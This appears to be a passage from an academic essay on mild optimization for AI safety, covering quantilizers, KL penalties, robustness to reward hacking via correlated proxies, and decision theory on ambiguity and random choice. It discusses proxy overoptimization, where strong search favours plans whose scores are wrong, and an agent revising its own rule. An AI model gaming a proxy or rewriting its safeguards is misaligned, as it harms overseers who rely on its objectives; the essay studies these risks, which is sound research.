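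Averaging the error differently gives other mild rules. If the designer has a ceiling on the average of |U − V|^s, for some power s above 1, the best rule is

p(a) ∝ base(a) · max(U(a) − b, 0)^(s−1),

where b is a threshold that depends on the ceiling. As s approaches 1, this becomes the quantilizer. With s = 2, each option's probability is proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. As s grows without limit, the rule approaches maximization over the options that the base distribution allows.

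These rules can behave very differently. In the 1,000-plan example, if the threshold admits the top tenth of the ordinary plans, the s = 2 rule picks the exotic plan about 30% of the time, while the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time. Someone who relies on a ceiling for squared errors assumes that very large errors are much rarer. On that assumption, it makes sense to treat most of a score of 30 as real.

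### What a KL penalty protects against

KL-regularized choice also has a worst-case interpretation. It comes from the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which expresses the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a maximum over all functions f of the options:

KL(p ‖ base) = max over f of { E_p[f] − log E_base[exp(f)] }.

To prove it, for any f, let r be the distribution r(a) = base(a) · exp(f(a)) / E_base[exp(f)]. Then KL(p ‖ r) = KL(p ‖ base) − E_p[f] + log E_base[exp(f)]. Since KL(p ‖ r) is never negative, E_p[f] − log E_base[exp(f)] is at most KL(p ‖ base), with equality when f(a) = log(p(a)/base(a)).

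Now set f = c/β, where c is the hidden cost and β is the price of moving away from the base distribution. Rearranging gives

E_p[c] ≤ β · KL(p ‖ base) + β · log E_base[exp(c/β)].

The average on the right, E_base[exp(c/β)], is called an exponential moment. If the designer knows only that it is at most M, the worst-case net value of p is

E_p[U] − β · KL(p ‖ base) − β · log M.

The last term is the same for every p, so the rule with the best worst case is KL-regularized choice. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves this for agents that act over many steps, with M = 1. The worst hidden penalty on an option is then β · log(p(a)/base(a)), positive for options the agent chooses more often than base does and negative for those it chooses less often. For the agent's best p, these penalties cancel the differences in score, so the agent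 is indifferent between all the options it might choose.

The guarantee depends on the limit on the exponential moment, which is much more demanding than a limit on the average. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. Keeping the exponential moment at 2 then requires a β of about 14.5, and at that β the best ordinary plan becomes only about 1.4 times as probable as it is under the base distribution. If the cost of the bad plan doubles to 200, the average cost doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but at the same β the exponential moment rises from 2 to nearly 1,000.

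This explains the earlier example in which a KL-regularized agent picked a market-crashing scheme 69% of the time. The scheme had a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and outscored everything else by 10β. If the other options have no hidden harm and the exponential moment is at most 2, the scheme's hidden harm is at most about 9.2β. That is less than its 10β lead, so the scheme is the best option even in the worst case. The agent's choice is therefore sensible given an assumption that its designer had no reason to make.

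### Every penalty is robust to something

Critics of the worst-case defense point out that almost any sensible penalty is the best response to some worst case. The reason is general. Any convex penalty Ω(p) can be written, under mild technical conditions, as

Ω(p) = max over c of { E_p[c] − Ω*(c) },

where the function Ω* depends on Ω. Maximizing E_p[U] − Ω(p) therefore gives the same choice as playing against an imaginary opponent who can impose any cost c but has to pay Ω*(c) to do so. Brekelmans and colleagues work out the costs available to this opponent for a whole family of divergences, and each one gives a different set. A similar fact weakens appeals to expected utility, since almost any choice maximizes expected utility for some beliefs.

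The objection is correct, and it means an optimality theorem doesn't by itself favor quantilizers over other mild rules. Which rule is optimal depends on the choice of set, so a defender has to argue that the quantilizer's set matches what designers know. A good argument for this is that the set depends on one number, an average over ordinary options, which people can try to measure. An exponential moment is much harder to estimate, because rare, very costly cases dominate it, and those are the cases most likely to be missing from the data.

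Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a different piece of knowledge, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy, which acts as the base distribution. Rescale both rewards so that under the reference policy they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the rescaled proxy R. The true reward must then be r · R + √(1 − r²) · Z, where Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with R. The worst possible Z gives the guarantee

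r · E_p[R] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ²(p ‖ base) − E_p[R]²),

where χ²(p ‖ base) = Σ base(a) · (p(a)/base(a) − 1)². Like the s = 2 rule, this penalizes the square of the change in probability.

The tests covered simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a small grid world and language-model training. The method's worst-case returns beat those of an earlier method with a simpler χ² penalty, and its true rewards were competitive. A second version used a smaller set of possible rewards, which gives a better guarantee only if the set contains the true reward. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed. This version's policy did best when the worst case stayed within those features. When the true reward used features that were missing in training, its advantage shrank, while the policy trained on the larger set hardly suffered.

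The guarantee of Liu and colleagues also covers only behavior that the reference policy sometimes shows. For other behavior, the correlation gives no information and the worst-case reward has no lower bound. In theory, the penalty there is large enough to keep the agent away, but in practice a neural network has to estimate the ratio p(a)/base(a). The earlier method trained this network only briefly, and the policy still visited situations the reference policy never reached. Training the network more thoroughly reduced this a great deal.

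### Hidden benefits

Taylor's proof requires that costs are never negative. Hidden effects could instead be good or bad, with the designer knowing only that they roughly cancel under the base distribution. Suppose one of the 100 top-scoring plans does harm worth 1,000,000, and one plan outside the top 100 does good worth 1,000,000. The base distribution breaks even. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the harmful plan 1% of the time and never picks the beneficial one, so it loses 10,000 on average. This loss grows in proportion to the harm and has no upper bound.

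In this situation, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee. Every other rule gives some option more than its base probability and some other option less. In the worst case, the harm comes from the first and the benefit from the second.

This may describe large, open-ended tasks realistically. An ordinary decision can have effects that spread for decades, and most of them may cancel out without anyone tracking them. People also do good that is not part of any stated goal. A laboratory technician may notice something odd during routine work and start an important line of research, but an agent that chooses plans by the number of tests completed would rarely leave time for that.

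The proof does hold if the designer can limit the harms separately from the benefits, but that takes more evidence than people usually have. They usually know that ordinary behavior turns out tolerably well overall, which describes only the balance of good and bad effects. A ceiling on the average size of the error, |U − V|, also covers effects in both directions, but if huge effects are canceling out, that average is huge too and the resulting guarantee is worthless.

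Mildness also loses its advantage if no single option can do much harm. Suppose the average cost in the 1,000-plan example is still 0.1 but no plan can cost more than 1. Taking the best ordinary plan then guarantees at least 1.3, while the quantilizer with q = 0.25 guarantees only 0.5. Quantilizing works best for tasks where a few options could be disastrous and surprises are seldom very good.

### Ten bits of choice

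One critic argues that a quantilizer is just a maximizer whose power to choose is limited. Picking one option from N equally probable ones takes log₂ N bits, so a quantilizer can use about log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 10 for q = 0.001, and 30 for q = 10⁻⁹.

The critic compares a quantilizer with a maximizer that can only use strategies described in at most n bits. If the base distribution favors short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy has a base probability of around 2^−n, and a quantilizer with q slightly below that does at least as well. Conversely, in a fixed sequence of pseudo-random draws from the base distribution, a strategy from the top fraction q will almost certainly turn up within a few times 1/q draws. Its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down, plus a few more, so a maximizer with that many bits can specify it. Researchers at MIRI had already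 considered controlling a powerful system by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea, so the critic concluded that quantilizing fails too.

The comparison is right about how well the two agents score, up to a fixed number of extra bits, but every ten extra bits multiply Taylor's limit on harm by about 1,000. The argument also assumes a base distribution that favors short descriptions. An instruction such as "build a more powerful optimizer" is short, so such a distribution might give it a high probability, which would make quantilizing from that distribution dangerous at almost any q. If the base distribution instead reflects what careful people do, the same ten bits select the best of about 1,000 fairly careful actions. The objection is therefore strongest against a poorly chosen base distribution.

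A maximizer with limited choice can also have Taylor's protection if it draws its options afresh at random each time. Best-of-N selection can pick an option only if it is among the N draws, so it makes no option more than N times as probable as under the base distribution. In the 1,000-plan example, best-of-10 picks the exotic plan about 1% of the time, as does the quantilizer with q = 0.1. If the exotic plan is harmless, best-of-10 averages about 1.1 and the quantilizer about 1.2, consistent with the optimality proof.

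### Who supplies the bound

All these guarantees depend on a number that somebody has to estimate. For a quantilizer, that number is the share of disasters in the base distribution, and the most direct way to estimate it is to try plans drawn from that distribution. Suppose a designer tries 1,000 such plans and none is disastrous. This shows, with 95% confidence, that disasters make up less than 0.3% of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might still choose a disaster up to 3% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 up to 30%. To bring the bound for q = 0.01 below 1 in 1,000, the designer would need about 300,000 trials without a disaster.

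People have already tried everyday actions many times, but only under past conditions and with people acting one at a time. An action that is harmless when one person takes it may not be harmless when a machine takes it in 10,000 places at once. Testing new kinds of action is itself dangerous. The designer also cannot learn how bad the worst disaster could be by counting disasters.

The bound applies to a single draw, so it can give weaker protection when an agent makes many decisions. According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. As an invented example, suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and people take each step 1% of the time, independently of the others, so the base probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000,000. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1 can take each step up to 10% of the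 time, which raises the probability of disaster to as much as 1 in 1,000. If it quantilizes once over complete three-step plans, the probability is at most 1 in 100,000. But a real agent has to respond to events, and drawing each step so that the complete plans have the right probabilities can take a great deal of computation. According to the same announcement, ordinary quantilizers also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

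Other guarantees need numbers that are at least as hard to find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* assumes a ceiling on the proxy's error that may rise with distance from the base policy. If an agent must stay within some distance of that policy, the ceiling at that distance limits how much the proxy can overrate its behavior. But the paper leaves estimating a useful ceiling for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem. This is harder than measuring average error on ordinary options, because it concerns behavior that nobody has observed much.

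Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose their correlation r. They trained policies with several values and kept the value that gave the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose monitoring. This procedure finds a value that produces a good guarantee, but it doesn't show that the proxy and the true reward are correlated to that degree.

An error in k can greatly reduce the net value. Suppose the designer of the 1,000-plan agent thinks the average hidden cost is 0.01 when it is really 0.1. The designer sets q to 0.04 and expects a net value of at least 1.2, but the worst case is about −1, which is worse than drawing a plan at random. If the designer instead thinks the average is 0.1 when it is really 0.01, q is set to 0.25 and the net value is about 0.9 instead of 1.2. Underestimating k therefore loses about 1.5, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for overestimating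 it.

A designer who is torn between the two values of k could give each a probability of one half. The guaranteed value is linear in k, so only the average, 0.055, matters, and the best q is about 0.15. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning applied to the designer's own uncertainty. A designer who insists on q = 0.25 is refusing to average over the unknown k, and needs a reason to think that refusal is rational.

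## Whether aversion to unknown probabilities is rational

Suppose the average hidden cost might be either 0.01 or 0.1. Choosing q = 0.25 instead of q = 0.15 raises the guaranteed net value by 0.07 if the cost is 0.1 and lowers it by 0.17 if the cost is 0.01. This makes q = 0.25 the worse choice for anyone who thinks the higher cost is less than about 72% likely, but the designer can answer that they have no idea how likely it is.

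Decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty where a person has no single probability they trust. They have argued since 1961 about whether a rational person may pay to avoid it.

### Ellsberg's urn

The argument began with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and four bets each pay 10 units of utility on different colors.

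| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Black | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 6.67 |
| Red or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 to 10 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

People commonly choose the bet Red over the bet Black, but the bet Black or yellow over the bet Red or yellow. Both times they pick the bet whose odds they know. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the extensive experimental literature that followed.

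No single probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring Red to Black implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring Black or yellow to Red or yellow implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). Risk aversion can't explain the pattern either, because the bets all have the same two prizes and differ only in the chance of winning.

### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler published a rule that allows both choices. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of one, and it values a bet f at

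min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. For the urn, C contains every distribution with P(red) = 1/3. The value of each bet is then the lower end of its range in the table: 3.33 for Red, 0 for Black, 3.33 for Red or yellow and 6.67 for Black or yellow. An agent that follows this rule makes the common choices.

The rule violates one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle (P2). Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some state, changing that amount should not change which bet a person prefers. "Red" and "Black" both pay 0 if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to 10 turns "Red" into "Red or yellow" and "Black" into "Black or yellow", so someone who prefers "Red" to "Black" should also prefer "Red or yellow" to "Black or yellow".

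Gilboa and Schmeidler study bets whose prizes can themselves be lotteries with known odds. The principle's counterpart in this setting is independence, which says that if f is better than g, then mixing each with any third bet h, in the same proportions, makes the mixture with f better than the mixture with g. They require this only when h has the same prize in every state, and call the weaker condition certainty-independence. They also assume uncertainty aversion, which says that if a person is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Mixing can help because each bet may pay off where the other fails, as when a coin toss decides between betting on Black and betting on Yellow. The remaining axioms are standard, such as a complete and transitive ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person satisfies all the axioms exactly when some utility function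 and some closed convex set of distributions represent their choices by the formula above.

Mild optimization fits this rule if we treat the true utility function as the unknown state. Each candidate function then corresponds to a color of ball, and the set of utility functions in an infrafunction to the set of priors. Taking the lowest value over that set is the same as taking the lowest expected payoff over a set of admissible weights on the candidates.

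### When the ball is not yellow

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) makes the most detailed case against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after having all its implications explained. Ellsberg's choices look sensible one at a time, so they examine what happens when information arrives between decisions.

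Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow before it chooses a color. A yellow ball pays 10 at once. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent bets on red or black. Planning to bet on black amounts to holding Black or yellow, worth 6.67, and planning to bet on red amounts to holding Red or yellow, worth 3.33, so the agent plans to bet on black.

Now it learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule:

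P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + P(black)).

The probability of red ranges from 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are black, to 1, if none are. The lowest expected payoff is now 3.33 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red, abandoning its plan in the situation the plan was for.

The agent reverses itself because a bet on black or yellow has a known two-thirds chance of winning, however many balls are black, and that certainty about the odds is lost once yellow is ruled out. An agent with a single prior never reverses itself in this way. Yellow adds the same amount to the expected value of both plans, so the agent's choice between them depends on the same comparison of red and black that it makes after the news.

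An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal can lose money for certain. Suppose it can take the Red or yellow bet for free, or pay 0.1 to learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. It pays, intending to bet on black, but then bets on red. It ends up with Red or yellow minus 0.1, which is worse than the free bet whatever color the ball is.

### Ways to avoid the reversal

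An agent can avoid that loss by predicting its own behavior. But suppose it can choose now between the bets "Red or yellow" and "Black or yellow", or wait for the news and choose afterwards. If it chooses now, it takes "Black or yellow", which is worth 6.67. If it waits, it knows it will bet on red, so waiting is worth only 3.33. It would therefore pay up to 3.33 to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who prefers not to look at the data should be embarrassed. They find this preference especially strange here, since the usual reason for allowing ambiguity is that people lack reliable information.

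The agent could also stick to its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff developed a rule for this, under which the agent drops any distributions that would make it abandon the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the agent's choice can then depend on a sunk cost. Suppose a yellow ball pays 10 if the agent spends 3 in advance, and nothing otherwise. Spending the money and planning to bet on black is worth 3.67, and keeping the money and planning to bet on red is worth 3.33, so the agent spends it. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, it must bet on black, and it drops every distribution with fewer than about 15 black balls to make that bet look best. Had the price been 3.50, the agent would have kept its money, kept all its distributions and bet on red. The agent gets the same news and faces the same remaining choice in both cases, which differ only in whether it has already spent money it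 can't get back.

A further approach limits which sets of distributions an agent may have. In Epstein and Schneider's model of recursive multiple priors, the set must be rectangular. This means that if P and Q are in the set, so is the distribution that takes the probability of the news from P and the probabilities after the news from Q:

R(ω) = P(E) · Q(ω | E),

for every outcome ω in E, where E is the event that the agent learns. An agent with a rectangular set never reverses its plans when it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule.

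The urn's set is rectangular if the agent will learn only whether the ball is red, but not if the agent will learn whether it is yellow. Suppose P has no black balls and Q has no yellow balls. P gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and Q gives red a probability of 1/3 once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows it is 1/3.

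We could add all such combinations to the set. The agent would then be consistent but would no longer use the fact that 30 balls are red. The probability of red could be anything from 1/9 to 1, so Black or yellow would be worth 0 and Red or yellow would be worth 3.33. The agent would still prefer Red to Black but would no longer make Ellsberg's other choice, Black or yellow over Red or yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to the whole approach because they think a theory of rational choice should guide people's choices whatever information they get, including partial information such as "not yellow".

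### Two out of three

The economist Marciano Siniscalchi accepts nearly all of these examples but rejects the verdict. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, he lists three properties that a theory of choice over time might have: room for any attitude to ambiguity; consequentialism, meaning that a choice depends only on what can still happen; and dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent carries out its plans. A theory can have any two of these in full, and Siniscalchi thinks that which two to keep is a matter of taste.

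He would give up dynamic consistency and have the agent predict its own choices. An agent that refuses information is then weighing the value of the news against the drawback of leaving the choice to its later self. To show this, he changes the example so that the news is useful. The agent can choose now between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black, or it can wait to learn whether the ball is yellow and then bet on any color that is still possible. If it could bind itself in advance, it would bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black otherwise, which is worth 6.67 instead of 3.33. Since it can't, it will bet on red when the ball isn't yellow, and the benefit disappears. An agent that can commit itself never loses by receiving information, because it can always commit to ignoring it.

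Siniscalchi compares this to a smoker who throws away their cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison and objected that a craving is a fact about the smoker's body, while a decision model is something a person made up and can change after seeing its consequences. Siniscalchi replies that we should study preferences only after the person has had every chance to reconsider them. If the preferences remain, he sees no objective way to call a craving legitimate and a change of mind about the urn unreasonable.

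This reply works better for people than for designed machines. Someone who has reflected and still wants to bet on red may be entitled to that preference. But a designer can choose the machine's preferences, so making it give something up to avoid learning things is a drawback in a rule when others are available. Siniscalchi also agrees with the critics that an agent that doesn't foresee its reversals is irrational, and he has doubts about dropping distributions to save a plan. In one of his examples, an agent that does this treats the same odds as known or unknown depending on what a yellow ball would have paid.

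### Made-up probabilities

The objections so far concern whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that rationality also requires beliefs that the agent can justify. Someone who remains certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence, can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Gilboa et al. also give the example of a person who is asked whether all cydophines are abordites and has no idea what either word means. Any probability between 0 and 1 is consistent, but they consider it irrational to pick one and insist that it is the probability.

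The same problem arises when a public health official must decide whether to add a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. It also arises when a government must decide whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. If a 90% probability that the country is building them would favor war and a 20% probability would not, Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to choose 90% arbitrarily and act on it. They describe two common ways to proceed, which are to prepare for the worst case or to keep to a default, such as established medical practice or peace, unless there is good reason to depart from it. They think neither is perfectly rational, but that satisfying the axioms with an invented prior isn't either, and that in some situations no choice is.

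A quantilizer uses its base distribution as a default and limits how far it departs from that default. This limit is the best response to a worst case.

Gilboa and colleagues also find P2 less compelling when nobody can observe the states it refers to. In the three-color urn, the agent can find out whether the ball was yellow. In another of Ellsberg's experiments, people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 black and 50 red balls than on a draw from an urn with 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. Showing that this preference violates P2 requires states that list what both urns would have produced, but the person draws from only one urn and never learns which state was true. The 1,000-plan example is more like this second experiment, because a state there lists the true utility of all 1,000 plans, and an agent that carries out one plan never learns what the other 999 would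 have been worth.

Their argument against invented priors also applies to invented sets of priors. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that maxmin expected utility merely replaces one subjective prior with a subjective set of them. In the urn, the set comes from what everyone knows about its contents. A designer who has measured a ceiling on the average hidden cost can justify a set in a similar way, but one who guesses that the cost is between 0.01 and 0.1 can justify that range no better than a probability of one half on each end. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, grant that Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley exposed an important weakness in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

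Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a middle position. He agrees that the literature has failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than avoid ambiguity itself. He holds that robust choices depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This view suits mild optimization better than a preference for known odds does, because a designer can choose a quantilizer without disliking ambiguity, simply to get a result that holds up if the hidden cost is in an unlucky place.

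Philosophers have a parallel debate about imprecise probability, the view that a rational person's confidence can be a range instead of a number. Adam Elga raised an objection in 2010 that we can adapt to the urn. One bet pays 15 if the ball is black and costs 10 otherwise. A second bet reverses these payoffs, so the two together pay 5 for certain. A maxmin agent that judges each bet separately values them at −10 and −1.67 and refuses both. An agent that considers both offers together accepts them, so the objection applies to agents that evaluate each bet separately.

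### Who sets the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why Ellsberg's choices appeal to people. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about it than the person who takes it, or can influence the result, so caution about unknown odds is sensible. People mistakenly carry this habit into experiments where nobody can change what is in the urn. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the subjects who could correctly combine two stages of known odds were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it.

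Siniscalchi doubts that a mistaken habit could account for results from so many countries, age groups and backgrounds, and he points to experiments that tried to control for it. Even if he is right, this is evidence about what people do, and a common choice can still be a mistake, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein say about sunk costs.

They accept that avoiding unknown odds is perfectly rational when another party can influence those odds, and this exception may be the more useful part of their account for a designer. Nobody has tampered with the plans in the 1,000-plan example, but a strong search for high scores might favor plans whose scores are wrong, which would work against the designer much as a dishonest dealer would. If so, a designer could justify a worst-case rule without accepting the choices in Ellsberg's urn example.

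### A quantilizer that looks out of the window

The objections about information do apply to a mild optimizer that acts in several steps. Suppose the colors in the urn stand for three things a user might want. The agent knows that a third of users want the first but has no probabilities for the other two. With the payoffs above, a maxmin agent that predicts its own choices would give up some of its payoff to avoid asking the user whether they want the third, although most designers would want it to ask.

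Even irrelevant news can cause problems. Suppose the agent in the 1,000-plan example must act on a day that is equally likely to be wet or dry, and the weather doesn't affect the plans. The designer knows only that ordinary behavior has an average hidden cost of at most 0.1 across both kinds of day. Before the weather is known, the best policy is to quantilize with q = 0.25 whether it is wet or dry, which guarantees about 0.5.

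On a wet day, the agent recalculates because all of the hidden cost might fall on wet days and average 0.2 on them. The best q for that cost is about 0.4, so the agent switches to it. By the same reasoning, it also switches to 0.4 on a dry day. Judged the day before, this policy guarantees only 0.43, so the agent would give up as much as about 0.07 to avoid learning the weather. With ten equally likely kinds of weather, the cost on any one kind of day could average 1. The agent would then always choose a q of about 0.9 and hardly do better than the base distribution.

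The agent goes wrong by becoming pessimistic again after each piece of news. The cost can't all fall on wet days and also all fall on dry days, but the agent assumes the worst about whichever kind of day it is. The remedies match those for the urn. If we make the set rectangular by allowing an average cost of 0.2 on both kinds of day, the agent is consistent, but it always uses a q of 0.4 and ignores the designer's knowledge that the overall average is at most 0.1. If the designer can show that the average cost is at most 0.1 on each kind of day separately, the agent can keep to q = 0.25, but the designer has to measure more.

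### Choosing the rule once

The simplest remedy is for the designer to fix q at 0.25 and not let the agent recalculate it. The agent then has no plan to reverse and no reason to avoid the weather report. Fixing q gives the agent the ability to commit, which Siniscalchi's agent lacked. The agent can still use what it learns, since the designer can decide in advance how it should respond to each thing it might learn. It also doesn't have to distort its beliefs to stick to its plan, as it would under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, because the designer has already reasoned about hidden costs and the agent has no beliefs about them.

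The dynamic objections don't apply if the designer chooses q once, in advance, and the agent keeps to that choice. They do apply if the designer revises q after every report from the field, assuming the worst each time, or if the agent can rewrite its own rule.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein would not fully accept this. They argue that we can't call a principle rational in some decisions if it has absurd implications in others, because nobody may choose which of its implications to accept. But the argument for a quantilizer depends only on what this designer knows about this problem. It doesn't require maxmin expected utility to be a general theory of rational choice, so it rests on a weaker claim than the one Al-Najjar and Weinstein attack. Gilboa and colleagues hold that a person may follow a principle in one kind of problem and not in another.

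### Caution without a worst case

A designer who is averse to ambiguity doesn't have to consider only the worst case. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model gives each possible probability distribution a weight and adds up the results after passing them through a concave function φ, which makes bad results count for more than good ones. Applied to the unknown hidden cost k, it tells the designer to maximize

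Σ μ(k) · φ(G(q, k)),

where μ(k) is the weight on k and G(q, k) is the net value that the quantilizer guarantees. With equal weights on 0.01 and 0.1 and φ(x) = −exp(−5x), the best q is about 0.22. That is between the 0.15 that maximizes the average guarantee and the 0.25 that guards against the higher cost. A more sharply curved φ brings the choice closer to 0.25. However, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticisms cover this model as well, since it also violates the sure-thing principle, and the designer has to supply the weights.

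Ordinary risk aversion can produce the same caution without violating any of Savage's axioms. It can't explain Ellsberg's choices over a single draw, but Halevy and Feltkamp showed that it can when several draws depend on the same unknown. Suppose the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and someone draws twice, putting the ball back in between. Betting on red both times wins twice with probability 1/9 and never with probability 4/9. Betting on black both times wins twice with probability 2/9 and never with probability 5/9. Both average two thirds of a win, but the results for black are more spread out, so a risk-averse person prefers red. For the same reason, they prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow, so they make both of Ellsberg's choices with a single prior.

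A machine's decisions often resemble repeated draws from the same urn. If thousands of copies use one proxy, an error in it affects them all, so their losses add up instead of averaging out. A designer who is risk-averse about the total therefore has reason to prefer plans whose value doesn't depend on the doubtful part of the proxy. Armstrong's agent similarly became cautious when its goal gave large losses heavy weight.

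This explanation still requires a prior, which the quantilizer's designer claimed not to have. It also doesn't justify choosing a plan at random, because an agent with one prior and one utility function gains nothing by randomizing.

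## Whether it can be rational to choose at random

Quantilizers and KL-regularized agents choose their actions at random. Many decision theorists think that a rational agent never needs to do this, and they can prove it for an agent with one probability distribution and one utility function.

### Why a mixture can't beat its best option

Suppose an agent takes each option a with probability p(a). The expected utility of this mixture is the average Σ p(a) · EU(a). If m is the highest expected utility of any single option, the mixture falls short of m by

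m − Σ p(a) · EU(a) = Σ p(a) · (m − EU(a)).

No term on the right is negative, so a mixture is never better than the best option, and it is equally good only if every option it might select is as good as the best.

A KL-regularized agent with a uniform base distribution and β = 1 follows the softmax choice rule at temperature 1. Given two options worth 1 and 0, it takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27% of the time, so it loses 0.27 per choice on average. With β = 0.5 it still takes the worse option 12% of the time.

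We can see where this randomness comes from by rewriting the agent's objective as

Σ p(a) · [U(a) + β · log base(a)] − β · Σ p(a) · log p(a).

The first sum lowers each option's score for being unusual. It is linear in p, so an agent that maximized it alone would always take a single option, the same one that the KL-regularized agent is most likely to take. The second term is β times the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. The agent randomizes only because its objective rewards unpredictability. In the two-option example, randomizing adds 0.58 through the entropy term and loses 0.27 on the first sum. A defender of the rule has to explain why the objective should reward unpredictability.

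The theorem assumes that the coin is independent of the state of the world. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, imagines a traveler choosing between a tight flight connection and a safe one. She would use a coin that picked the tight connection only on days without delays, but no ordinary coin does that. The theorem also assumes that she doesn't care how she chooses. If both trips are equally good, she may toss a coin, but she has no reason to prefer tossing to picking one herself. Zollman adds that by tossing a coin she chooses to know less about her own action than she could, which is odd for someone who never pays to avoid free information.

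### Independence and betweenness

The objection doesn't need numerical utilities. It is enough that preferences obey independence, so that mixing two options with a third in the same proportions never changes which of them the agent prefers. Suppose an agent prefers the mixture M = pA + (1 − p)B both to A and to B. Applying independence twice gives

M = pM + (1 − p)M ≻ pA + (1 − p)M ≻ pA + (1 − p)B = M,

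where ≻ means "is preferred to". The first step replaces some of M with A, which the agent likes less, and the second replaces the rest with B. The agent would have to prefer M to itself.

Betweenness is weaker than independence and requires only that a mixture of two options rank between them, or level with both if the agent is indifferent. Some alternatives to expected utility theory drop independence but keep betweenness, so they still rule out a strict preference for mixing. The worst-case rule that supports the quantilizer violates both axioms.

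An agent may also prefer mixing because it likes risk. Zollman gives an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent may give extra weight to its chances of doing well. One option yields −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise, and another yields 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. An agent that replaces each probability p of doing better with √p values the options at about 1.4 and 1.8, and a mixture with 52% on the first option at about 2.4. We therefore can't tell from an agent's preference for mixing whether it is cautious.

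### What money pumps prove

Critics of random choice often argue that it leaves an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers a coin toss between A and B to either one, and the coin lands on A. Someone offers another toss for a penny. If the agent judges its situation afresh, it accepts, because it still prefers a toss to A. It accepts again after each toss, losing pennies without getting anything better than A or B. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

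Some writers on AI safety have concluded that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility, because they believe coherence theorems show that any other agent will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that these theorems exist. Savage's theorem, for example, derives expected-utility maximization from axioms and doesn't mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments make the link with exploitation, and they need assumptions of their own.

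Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) claims to give compelling money-pump arguments for independence and for completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's argument for independence presupposes completeness, and he thinks the argument for completeness fails.

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If it were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would prefer the egg with the dollar. The agent might therefore swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But its preferences don't require it to make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned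 down.

This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would conflict with its preferences only if B were worse than A and C were worse still. But then turning down A could only have led to something worse, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

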